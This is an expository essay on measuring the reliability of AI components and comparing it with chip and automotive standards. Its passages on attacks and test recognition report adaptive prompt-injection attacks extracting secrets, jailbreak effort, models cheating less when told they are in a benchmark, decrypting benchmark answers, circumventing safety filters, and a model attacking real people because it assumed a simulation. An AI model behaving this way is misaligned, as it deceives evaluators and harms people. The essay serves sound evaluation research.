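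The most direct measurement of joint failure comes from Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They gave pairs of AI agents 18,000 tasks and scored the results by fixed rules, with no AI judge. The first agent always used the same model and handed its work to the second, whose model they varied:

| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, measured | First agent's failures that the second avoids |
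|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39% | 37% | 15% | 36% | 8% |
| Another model, same company | 39% | 51% | 20% | 38% | 3% |
| Another model, another company | 38% | 37% | 14% | 33% | 13% |

When the same model filled both roles, both agents failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Some of this overlap may come from the handoff, since poor work by the first agent can cause the second to fail. But same-model pairs that never saw each other's work still failed together on about 84% of such tasks, so the handoff can't explain all of it.

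Using a different model reduced the association between failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that using a different company's model did not reliably reduce it further, once they accounted for the higher failure rate of the second model from the same company. These tasks were hard for the agents, and failures that occur once in 1,000 messages might overlap less, or more, than failures on these tasks did.

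The last column of the table is the most useful for choosing a second model. If a backup caught only 13% of the emergencies the hospital model misses, the hospitals would go from 100 missed emergencies a day to 87, however good the backup's overall record was. A crude keyword filter might miss a third of all urgent messages and still catch half of the ones the model misses, which would reduce the number to 50.

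When a task needs both agents to succeed, shared failures are an advantage, because fewer tasks are lost if both agents fail on the same ones. In the same-model pairs, both agents succeeded on 60% of the tasks, whereas multiplying their separate success rates gives 38%. Multiplication therefore underestimates the reliability of a chain of steps and overestimates that of a backup.

### Bounds that do not assume independence

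Bhardwaj and colleagues also propose a way to certify a group of agents without assuming anything about how their failures are related. The tester measures how often each agent succeeds and how often each pair and each group of three succeed together, and puts a confidence interval around every figure. A computer then searches all the patterns of joint success that fit these intervals for the one in which the whole group succeeds least often.

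For four agents on 717 tasks, this gave a guarantee that all four would succeed on at least 41% of the tasks. They actually did so on 53%. Without the groups of three, the guarantee fell to 25%. The individual success rates alone may guarantee nothing, because if four agents each succeed less than 75% of the time, every task could have at least one agent that fails it.

The guarantee is conservative, and a direct count gives a tighter bound when the tester can make one. If the tester has run all four agents on the same 717 tasks and treats the tasks as independent draws, the ordinary calculation gives a lower bound of about 50%. The search is more useful when the tester has results for smaller groups of agents but has never run the whole group together.

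A common alternative is to fit a standard statistical curve to the way failures cluster. In one simulation with three agents, the true pattern matched the curve for each agent and each pair, but not for all three together. A lower bound that should have been correct 95% of the time was correct 36% of the time with 250 tasks and 1% of the time with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

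The hospitals have only two models to combine, so they can run both on the same messages and count the ones that both miss. To show with 95% confidence that at most one message in a million is missed by both, they would need to test three million messages without a joint miss, as many as they would need to show the same limit for a single model. The backup may lower the failure rate, but it does not shorten the test unless the hospitals assume that the two models fail independently.

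Comparing the two models' answers does not reveal the failures they share. Knight and Leveson describe a common argument that having two programs reduces the work of testing, because engineers need to check only the cases where the outputs differ. Suppose each hospital model misses 100 messages a day, including ten that both miss. Clinicians who read every message on which the models disagree will find 180 misses, each already caught by the other model, but they won't find the ten shared misses, which reached no nurse.

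### When a whole fleet fails together

Shared flaws also change how failures are spread over time. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of getting stuck on any given day. If they fail independently, one car gets stuck on an average day, and the chance that ten or more get stuck on the same day is about one in ten million. If they all get stuck under the same rare condition, which affects the whole city one day in 1,000, then all 1,000 get stuck together about once every three years and none get stuck on other days. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but 1,000 cars stopped at once could block ambulances, while the city can tow one car a day without much trouble.

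Waymo's freeway incidents of November 2026 were a small example of copies of a model not failing independently. California barred the whole fleet from freeways, whereas a regulator can deal with a worn brake by taking that one car off the road.

Shared errors can have a similar effect across separate organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked people independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer picked a language model at random to do the ranking, around 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, but a good applicant whom the models misjudge has few other employers to try.

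The advantage of identical copies is that one correction repairs all of them. Replacing a chip that failed because of a speck of dust does not repair other chips with the same defect. Even when every chip shared a flaw, as with the Pentium, Intel had to offer each customer a new processor. If a nurse at one hospital notices that the model misreads a phrase for chest pain, the vendor can retrain the model once and send the updated version to every hospital, including those where no patient has used the phrase yet. All the hospitals' experience is also evidence about the same model, so forty hospitals could find within months a flaw that would take one hospital ten years to notice.

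The correction has to work, though, and Waymo's changes after the May incidents did not keep its cars out of construction zones. A faulty update spreads as easily as a good one, and a vendor that sends it to every hospital on the same day will have no unaffected copies to fall back on unless it kept the old version.

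## What if failures are sought out, or tests are recognised?

When engineers use laboratory results to predict chip failures in service, they rely on the facts that nobody directs heat or dust at the weakest chips and that a chip cannot detect a test. Neither can safely be assumed of a learned component, because people can search for inputs that make it fail, and language models can often distinguish tests from real use.

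### When someone chooses the inputs

An average failure rate weights each failing input by how often it occurs in service, but an attacker can change those frequencies by choosing the inputs. Intel put the Pentium's error rate at one in 9 billion random divisions, but anyone who knew Nicely's numbers could get a wrong answer from an affected computer on the first try.

At the hospitals, patients who are tired of waiting have a reason to look for wording that makes the model mark any message as urgent. False alarms have not counted as failures so far, but the hospitals would now have to count them. Suppose an ordinary test shows that the model wrongly marks one message in 1,000 as urgent, which is about 100 a day. Then one patient finds a sentence that always works and posts it on a forum. If one message in 20 includes it, the nurses get about 5,000 false alarms a day, and real emergencies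 wait behind them. The model has not changed and would still get the same score on the original test.

### Counting attempts

One measure suited to this case is how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Suppose a chatbot should refuse three equally large groups of requests, but gives in on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of attempts respectively:

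| Attempts per request | Weakest group | Middle group | Strongest group | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% | 88% |

For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts grows. The average over all requests shrinks much more slowly, because the requests that remain are the hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this to explain why the average often follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of unbroken requests by roughly the same number. This happens only if enough requests have very low success rates. With Llama 3 8B, too few requests did, so the average did not follow a power law.

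*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that attack success follows a clean power law, and fits a different distribution of success rates across requests. Earlier work reported that the power law gives way to an exponential at large numbers of attempts, which *Escaping Alignment* attributes to the limited size of the datasets. The same change occurs in the table. After a few thousand attempts only the strongest group is left, so the decline becomes exponential.

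The choice of curve matters to a vendor that can run only 100 attempts per request and wants to estimate what 100,000 would achieve. A vendor can limit attempts per account, but that does not stop an attacker with many accounts or a downloaded copy of the model.

### Expert hours and attackers who adapt

Skilled attackers learn from each refusal, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of their effort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. The underlying document,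 UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems.

Expert hours measure how long it takes to find a failure the first time, which depends on the expert, but anyone who learns the method afterwards can use it in minutes. If an expert gives up after 20 hours, the tester knows only that the search takes longer than that, just as a chip that still works at the end of its oven test has a lifetime longer than the test. Engineers have good methods for analysing such incomplete records, but these methods require more than a handful of experts, and experts tested next year will already know the tricks found this year.

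A defence can also look strong because its developers tested it against a fixed list of known attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) instead used a language model as an attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds based on the defender's replies. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into a model's input to override the ones it is supposed to follow. The attacker tried to extract secrets from nine defensive set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all the secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later.

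Only one defence held, a filter in ordinary software that checked each response before the user received it. None of the 15,000 attacks got past it. The attacks all came from one attacker, which built on its earlier attempts, so they were not independent draws and the rule of three cannot be used to bound the failure rate at one in 5,000. A better attacker might find a gap at once.

That better attacker may be a person. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences. The study included a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, in which entrants could see the AI agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt and revise their text. The paper says people are often the most effective attackers, particularly when a defence changes or depends on context.

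Developers can still use attack tests to compare models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection. Such a result is safer to read as a ranking against known attackers than as a failure rate.

### How evaluators rate attacks on chips

People attack chips too, especially the ones in smartcards. JEDEC's qualification tests apply stresses such as heat, moisture and voltage, but somebody with the right equipment could still extract the secret key from a chip that passed them all. Security certification is a separate process, in which evaluators rate how much effort an attack takes.

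*Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, bases this rating on the time, expertise and equipment an attack needs, and on the attacker's knowledge of the product and access to it. Under an earlier version of the method, published by the Joint Interpretation Library in 2020 under the same title, evaluators give separate points for finding an attack and for repeating it, then add them up. The two scores can differ greatly, for example once someone has published a script for the attack online.

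The same split would be useful for language models. An attack on a smartcard may need costly equipment and physical access to every card, but someone who has found a text that works against an online model can usually reuse it from anywhere. AISI's several hours cover only finding the attack, and repeating such an attack would score close to zero points. Neither rating predicts how often attacks will happen, so the hospitals could not convert one into failures per million messages.

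### Volkswagen's test mode

In the best-known case of a product recognising its test, Volkswagen installed car software that switched full emissions controls on only during official testing. According to the violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, which precisely followed the official test procedure. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

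The laboratory had measured the emissions correctly, and a thousand more tests would have given the same result because each would have triggered the same switch. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notified Volkswagen of the violation on 18 September 2015. *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reported ten days later that the agency would no longer rely on laboratory tests alone.

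Volkswagen programmed its switch on purpose, but a language model might acquire something similar without anyone intending it, if training leads it to treat artificial situations differently from real ones.

### How often models suspect a test

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and may not behave differently even if it suspects one. Researchers have measured the ability to recognise tests more thoroughly than unprompted recognition or its effect on behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark that asked nine leading models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. *EvalDetectBench* also found that results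 depend on how the question is worded, and that the best wording may differ between models.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models are better at recognising tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of six models, with a score above 0.7 for each. This shows that the models represent the distinction internally, but not that they use it.

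Voiced suspicion is easier to count, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such counts can change for reasons unrelated to suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them.

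Anthropic also checks whether a model suspects a test without saying so. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal state, and an AI judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model seems to have treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might do something harmful because it thinks no real people are involved.

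### Whether their behaviour changes

To measure how suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour, a tester has to vary the suspicion and compare the results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes doing this with a programming task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. A tester who reported the 7% would understate Fable 5.2's usual rate of cheating on this task by a factor of about five.

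The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but another observation also suggests this. Fable 5.2 cheated far less than other models on most of peralice's purpose-built traps, yet it exploited an unintended flaw in an ordinary programming benchmark.

OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it a purpose for the test did. Correct and incorrect purposes moved the results substantially in opposite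 directions.

This may also explain Fable 5.2's change, because peralice's line announced a test and also described the benchmark as measuring behaviour, which is close to its correct purpose. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to run the same task with a line that mentions a test but not its purpose.

Models can also mistake real use for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because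 the model thought it was in a simulation.

Tests of ability, too, can become unreliable when a model recognises them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

The accuracy of a failure-rate claim depends on how strongly a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. In the worst case, a model never fails when it suspects a test and never suspects one in service. If such a model suspected a test in 96% of test cases, only 12,000 of 300,000 clean results would be evidence of how it behaves in service, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. If it always suspected a test, the results would give no bound. OpenAI's results suggest that the error can also make a model look worse than it is. A vendor therefore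 cannot correct for suspicion with a standard safety margin, and has to measure the effect for its own model.

### Real traffic and monitoring in service

The hospitals can remove most of the clues by testing with stored messages. If the model receives yesterday's messages in the same format as today's, it cannot tell them apart. The hospitals can then again assume that the model behaves the same way in the test as in service, at least for a component that handles each message separately.

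Replaying stored traffic is harder for agents, because their actions change what happens next. If an agent under test opens a different file from the one in the recording, the tester has to invent the file's contents, which can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Stored traffic also contains few new kinds of attack and few of the rare, dangerous situations that safety tests are meant to cover. Testers need artificial cases for those, but they can run each one with and without hints that it is a test and publish the difference. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly.

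Monitoring in service goes further because it records failures under real conditions, including those that attackers cause. If the monitor checks every response, a model also has no unmonitored condition to recognise. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it covered. At a million responses a day, that limit would still allow up to 100 cases a day.

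The true number is higher if the monitor misses some cases, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks without detection. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Monitoring also starts only after release, so it can limit harm from a bad model but cannot support a promise made before anyone uses it.

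### Guarantees for every input in a set

A tester can avoid both problems by proving that a component gives the right answer for every input in a defined set. An attacker who stays within the set then cannot succeed, however many attempts they make. The proof also holds whether or not the model can recognise a test, because it covers every input in the set.

The tester can try every input in a small set. If ten words in a message each have three acceptable spellings, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions. At a tenth of a second each, the hospital model can process them all in under two hours. With 40 such words, processing every version would take about 39 billion years.

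For larger sets, the tester can calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose one step inside the model computes 2*a* − 3*b*, where *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.2. The result must lie between 0.2 and 0.9. The tester carries these ranges through every step to the final score. If the lowest possible score is still high enough for "urgent", the model cannot miss any message in the set.

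The ranges tend to become too wide because the calculation treats related numbers as unrelated. If a later step subtracts *a* from itself, the true answer is always 0, but the calculated range is −0.2 to 0.2. In a model with many steps, the final range may include both "urgent" and "routine". The tester then has no proof, even if the model is right about every message in the set.

For language, defining the set is a bigger difficulty. Given a photograph of a dog, an engineer can define the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount, and be fairly sure they all show the same dog. Nobody can list every way of describing a heart attack, and changing one word in a message can change the right answer.

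The hospitals can still get a guarantee of this kind from ordinary software by adding a rule that sends every message containing "chest pain" to a nurse, whatever the model answers. Engineers can check a rule that short by reading it, and an attacker can't override it by adding other text to the message. However, people who want to skip the queue would soon learn to type the phrase. The guarantee also covers only messages that contain those exact words, so a patient who types "chset pain" still depends on the model.

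## What do standards accept, and when must evidence be renewed?

Safety standards limit how often hardware may fail at random, but the main ones set no maximum error rate for a learned component, so the developer has to choose a target and justify it. Evidence that a component meets the target applies only to the version and kind of use that were tested, and the developer must renew it when either changes. Comparing the new version with the tested one can sometimes replace most of a new test.

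### One rule for hardware and another for software

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, the standard for electronic safety systems in road vehicles. As Salako and Muhammad explain, engineers first rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. Together, these ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest.

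The standard limits random hardware faults by level. Texas Instruments (2020) lists maximums of 10 FIT for level D and 100 FIT for levels B and C. Engineers divide this allowance among the parts. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a level D example in which the control unit takes up 3 FIT, leaving 7 FIT for everything else.

This sum leaves out software errors because, as Texas Instruments explains, it excludes systematic failures, which a rigorous development process can reduce and sometimes eliminate. ISO 26262 therefore requires a software development process that is stricter at higher levels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) counts 83 required methods and states the principle behind them, which is that enough rigour in development reduces the risk from software failures to an acceptable level.

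Under this accounting, the hospital model's servers would get a FIT figure and its misreadings would count as zero. Yet the vendor's promised rate of one missed emergency per million messages equals about 4.2 million FIT, which is 420,000 times the hardware limit for level D. Rigorous development also achieves less for this model than for ordinary software, because the model has no written rule for a reviewer to check.

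Aviation also sets failure-rate limits for hardware but, through DO-178C, development requirements for software. In 2019 SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee to write a standard for learned components in aircraft.

### When nothing has broken

ISO 21448 covers harm from a vehicle system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that can't make out a pedestrian against low sun. The standard requires a numerical acceptance criterion without specifying its value. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), engineers derive the criterion from a benchmark, such as accident statistics or the performance of an established system, then turn it into test targets with a clear pass mark. If they chose the death rate of American drivers, the target under the rule of three would be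 Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI in vehicles. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), it covers the model and the AI system around it, while ordinary code that prepares the model's inputs stays under ISO 26262. Engineers derive the AI system's safety requirements partly from a definition of its possible inputs and from weaknesses that appear in service, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026).

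*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already derived the component's permitted error rate from the safety target for the whole vehicle. The older standards do not show how to derive this rate for cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to a driver.

The derivation is hard because it depends on how strongly errors are correlated. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures of a pedestrian before the car has to brake, and the model misses a pedestrian in 1% of pictures. The model would miss the same person in all ten pictures about once in 10²⁰ encounters if the misses are independent, but once in 100 if whatever hides the person in one picture hides them in all ten. An engineer who does not know which case is closer to the truth cannot say what error rate per picture is low enough.

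Outside the car industry, the main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI technology into three classes by how far engineers can show that it is safe. Technology in the first class can go through the existing standards like any other software. Technology in the second cannot fully do so, but engineers can find extra methods that reduce the risk enough. For the third, nobody yet knows of such methods. The libraries that run a neural network can fall into the first class, but a deep learning model will probably fall into the second or third. For the hospital model, the extra methods might include the short rule that sends every message containing "chest pain" to a nurse.

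The report also gives developers four checks for their test data:

- Every dangerous situation from the hazard analysis appears in the data.
- The data cover the reasonable variations of each situation.
- There are enough examples, and they are diverse enough.
- The results stay the same under small changes that a person would consider irrelevant.

The report gives no formula for how much evidence is enough, but the intended reduction in risk should help determine the amount. The rule of three can supply the figure. The report also warns that good accuracy does not by itself establish safety.

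Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, the developer writes a safety case in which evidence and reasoning support every claim, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The standard has no pass mark for safety, so the developer has to propose one and defend it. For a learned component, most of the evidence will have to come from testing.

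*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compares these vehicle standards and finds that ISO/PAS 8800 gives the fullest guidance on machine learning. It also finds that the standards, even combined, do not cover all the weaknesses of neural networks.

Two government documents apply more widely. The US standards agency, NIST, has published a draft method called TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). According to Pan and colleagues, an organisation using it states its objectives, builds evaluations for its own context, takes the measurements and then questions the evidence. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk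 use, so the hospital model would probably qualify. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

Several of the standards are also changing. UL's *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* predicted in 2024 that the third edition would adapt the software rules to machine learning and appear in 2027. One part of that edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, was still a working draft in mid-2026. In February, ISO (2026) listed a new part of ISO/PAS 8800 on definitions, and in March it received a proposal for another on general requirements. TS 22440, a more binding successor to TR 5469, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period for the draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional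 safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for the requirements, says they add to existing safety standards rather than replace them.

| Document | Status in 2026 | Number for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 edition; third edition in draft | None; the FIT limits cover hardware only |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 edition | The developer derives one for the vehicle from a benchmark |
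| ISO/PAS 8800 | In use; new parts proposed | Assumes that the developer already has one |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | 2024 report; successor in draft | None |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | The developer proposes one |
| TEVV-Athlon | Public draft | None |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties postponed | The developer states its own |

### Old methods with new definitions

Researchers are also working out what to measure. Pan and colleagues want to keep the established methods of reliability engineering but redefine failure, exposure and repair.

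The standards count both wrong outcomes and unacceptable processes as failures. An agent fails if it completes its task by reading files it had no permission to open, and a model fails if it reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning. A model succeeds if it detects that it lacks the information to answer and passes the question to a person.

Both changes make failures harder to count. A tester can check a file permission in a log, but, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, the reasoning a model writes out may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. If handing a question to a person always counts as a success, a model that hands over every question never fails. If the hospital model marked all 100,000 messages a day as urgent, it would miss no emergencies but would be useless. A claim about failures therefore needs a limit on how often the component may pass work to a person.

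An agent's exposure can be measured in hours spent on tasks or the number of times it uses a tool. Public registries of AI incidents record what went wrong but not how much the systems were used, so Pan and colleagues use them to classify causes but not to calculate rates. They have found no public record of agents in service that links failures to exposure and software version.

Pan and colleagues count retraining, policy changes and stricter permissions as repairs. If an AI system changes itself and keeps the change, they treat that as a repair too, with its own version number, independent tests and, for important changes, a person's approval.

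A written reliability case states what the system is for, the conditions the case covers, what counts as a failure, the measurements and other evidence, the monitoring, and the limits of the claim. It also lists the changes after which the evidence must be renewed.

### Twelve measures instead of one

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) move further away from a single failure rate. They think an agent's average success rate hides too much, so they replace it with twelve measures in four groups. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks.

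| Group | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five runs of a task gave the same result, similar actions in a similar order, and similar costs | Results varied for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones |
| Robustness | How much success fell when tools failed, data formats changed or the instructions were reworded | Most models coped with failed tools and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
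| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matched its results and separated successes from failures | The match improved, but on the assistant tasks the separation did not |
| Safety | How often the agent broke a rule, and how serious the breach was | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach |

The overall score averages the first three groups. It rose only slightly over 24 months, much less than accuracy did. The score improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the assistant tasks. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still get a good score.

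The measure of consistent results, for example, gives an agent a score of (2*p* − 1)² on a task it completes in a share *p* of its runs. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because the measure is meant to be separate from ability.

This formula may explain part of the gap between reliability and accuracy. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 50% to 75%, its true consistency score rises only from 0 to 0.25. Going from 75% to 100% would add the remaining 0.75. Models in the middle of the range can therefore become much more accurate before their consistency scores rise much.

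The tests covered only one software set-up for each kind of task, and an AI judge scored the safety results. The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the companies have since released stronger ones. The customer-service set is also small because the researchers removed 24 of its original 50 tasks, which contained errors. The agents' confidence then matched their results better, because the old answer key had marked some correct answers as wrong.

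None of the twelve measures can replace a bound on rare failures. Even if an agent completed all 26 customer-service tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for such tasks would be about 11%. The measures are more useful as extra conditions. For example, the hospitals could require that the model rarely changes its answer when a patient rewords a message, and that it reports low confidence on the messages it gets wrong, so that nurses know which ones to check.

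Rabanser and colleagues would also make the requirements stricter as an agent becomes more independent. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten may be a good assistant to somebody who checks its work, but it would be unacceptable if nobody did.

### Which changes to a chip need new tests

Chip makers change their products all the time, and they have long had rules for how much of the evidence survives. JEDEC set them out in detail in the 2009 edition of JESD47, and JEDEC still covers changed processes in the 2025 edition. These are some of the 2009 rules:

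| Change | What the maker does |
|---|---|
| Shrinks the smallest features by more than 20% | Treats it as a new process |
| Adds a major circuit block, changes the bond wire or uses an unqualified factory line | Requalifies, with tests chosen for that change |
| Moves to a factory already qualified for the same process | Checks that the factory can make the product |
| Makes a minor change to the chip's logic | May only need to check that it works correctly |
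| Adjusts a setting within its specified range | Does not treat it as a major change |

For a change that affects many products, engineers list the structures it could affect and how those could fail, then choose tests for each possible failure. They run these tests on one lot from each of the three products most sensitive to the change. This works because engineers know roughly what such a change can affect. For example, a new bond wire may corrode or break, but it will not cause errors in the chip's arithmetic.

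The hospital model's vendor has no such list. Suppose it retrains the model on messages about a new drug's side effects. Retraining adjusts numbers that the model also uses for chest pain, so the model may become worse at recognising heart attacks. TR 5469 identifies this as a general problem with learned components: adding data to reduce one risk can weaken protection against another, and testers cannot check each protection separately. Even retraining on the same data can produce a model with the same accuracy and different mistakes.

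### Changes outside the model

A component's behavior can also change when its parameters stay the same. Many language models work from a prompt, a standing instruction that the vendor writes, and a new sentence in it can affect every answer. An agent's behavior also depends on its tools and documents. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, although no single part seems to have failed.

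The software that runs the model matters too. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described faults in its serving systems that made its models' answers worse for several weeks. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company spread its traffic. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's usual evaluations did not reveal the problem, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes.

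A chip maker's rules require only a brief check when production moves to an already qualified factory. Anthropic's experience is a reason for AI vendors to compare a model's answers on the old and new servers before moving it, even if they see the move as similar to a change of factory.

The hospitals could catch many such faults by running the same 10,000 stored messages through the live system every night, which would take about 17 minutes. If a fault changed one answer in 3,300, the first night's run would have a 95% chance of revealing it. A few answers may differ even without a fault. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the models' deliberate randomness where they could and still had to allow for variation from rounding and from how busy the servers were. The hospitals would need to measure this normal variation before setting an alarm.

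### When old evidence can be carried over

After a change, the vendor could run the new version on the 300,000 messages that clinicians have already judged. The right answers have not changed, so this needs only about eight hours of computing. JEDEC similarly allows chip makers to reuse units from nondestructive tests in other tests.

A vendor can keep reusing test messages until it trains or chooses a model based on the results. If it trains the next version on the messages that the last one missed, a clean result is no longer strong evidence about other messages. Choosing among versions causes a similar problem. Suppose the vendor tests 20 versions, each of which misses one emergency in 100,000 messages and has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If they miss different messages, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the vendor would then release that version with a claim that overstates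 the evidence.

It is safer to compare the new version with the tested one on fresh messages. When the new version misses an emergency, the old version either missed it too or marked it. The original test puts an upper bound on how often the old version misses emergencies, so the comparison only needs to examine messages that the old version marked and the new one didn't.

Suppose the vendor has changed only the serving software. It runs both versions on three million new messages, which takes one machine about a week, and no message loses its mark. By the rule of three, at most one message in a million does so, with 95% confidence. Adding this to the old bound gives

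1 in 100,000 + 1 in 1,000,000 = 1.1 in 100,000

No clinician has had to read anything. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the vendor can claim the total with at least 90% confidence.

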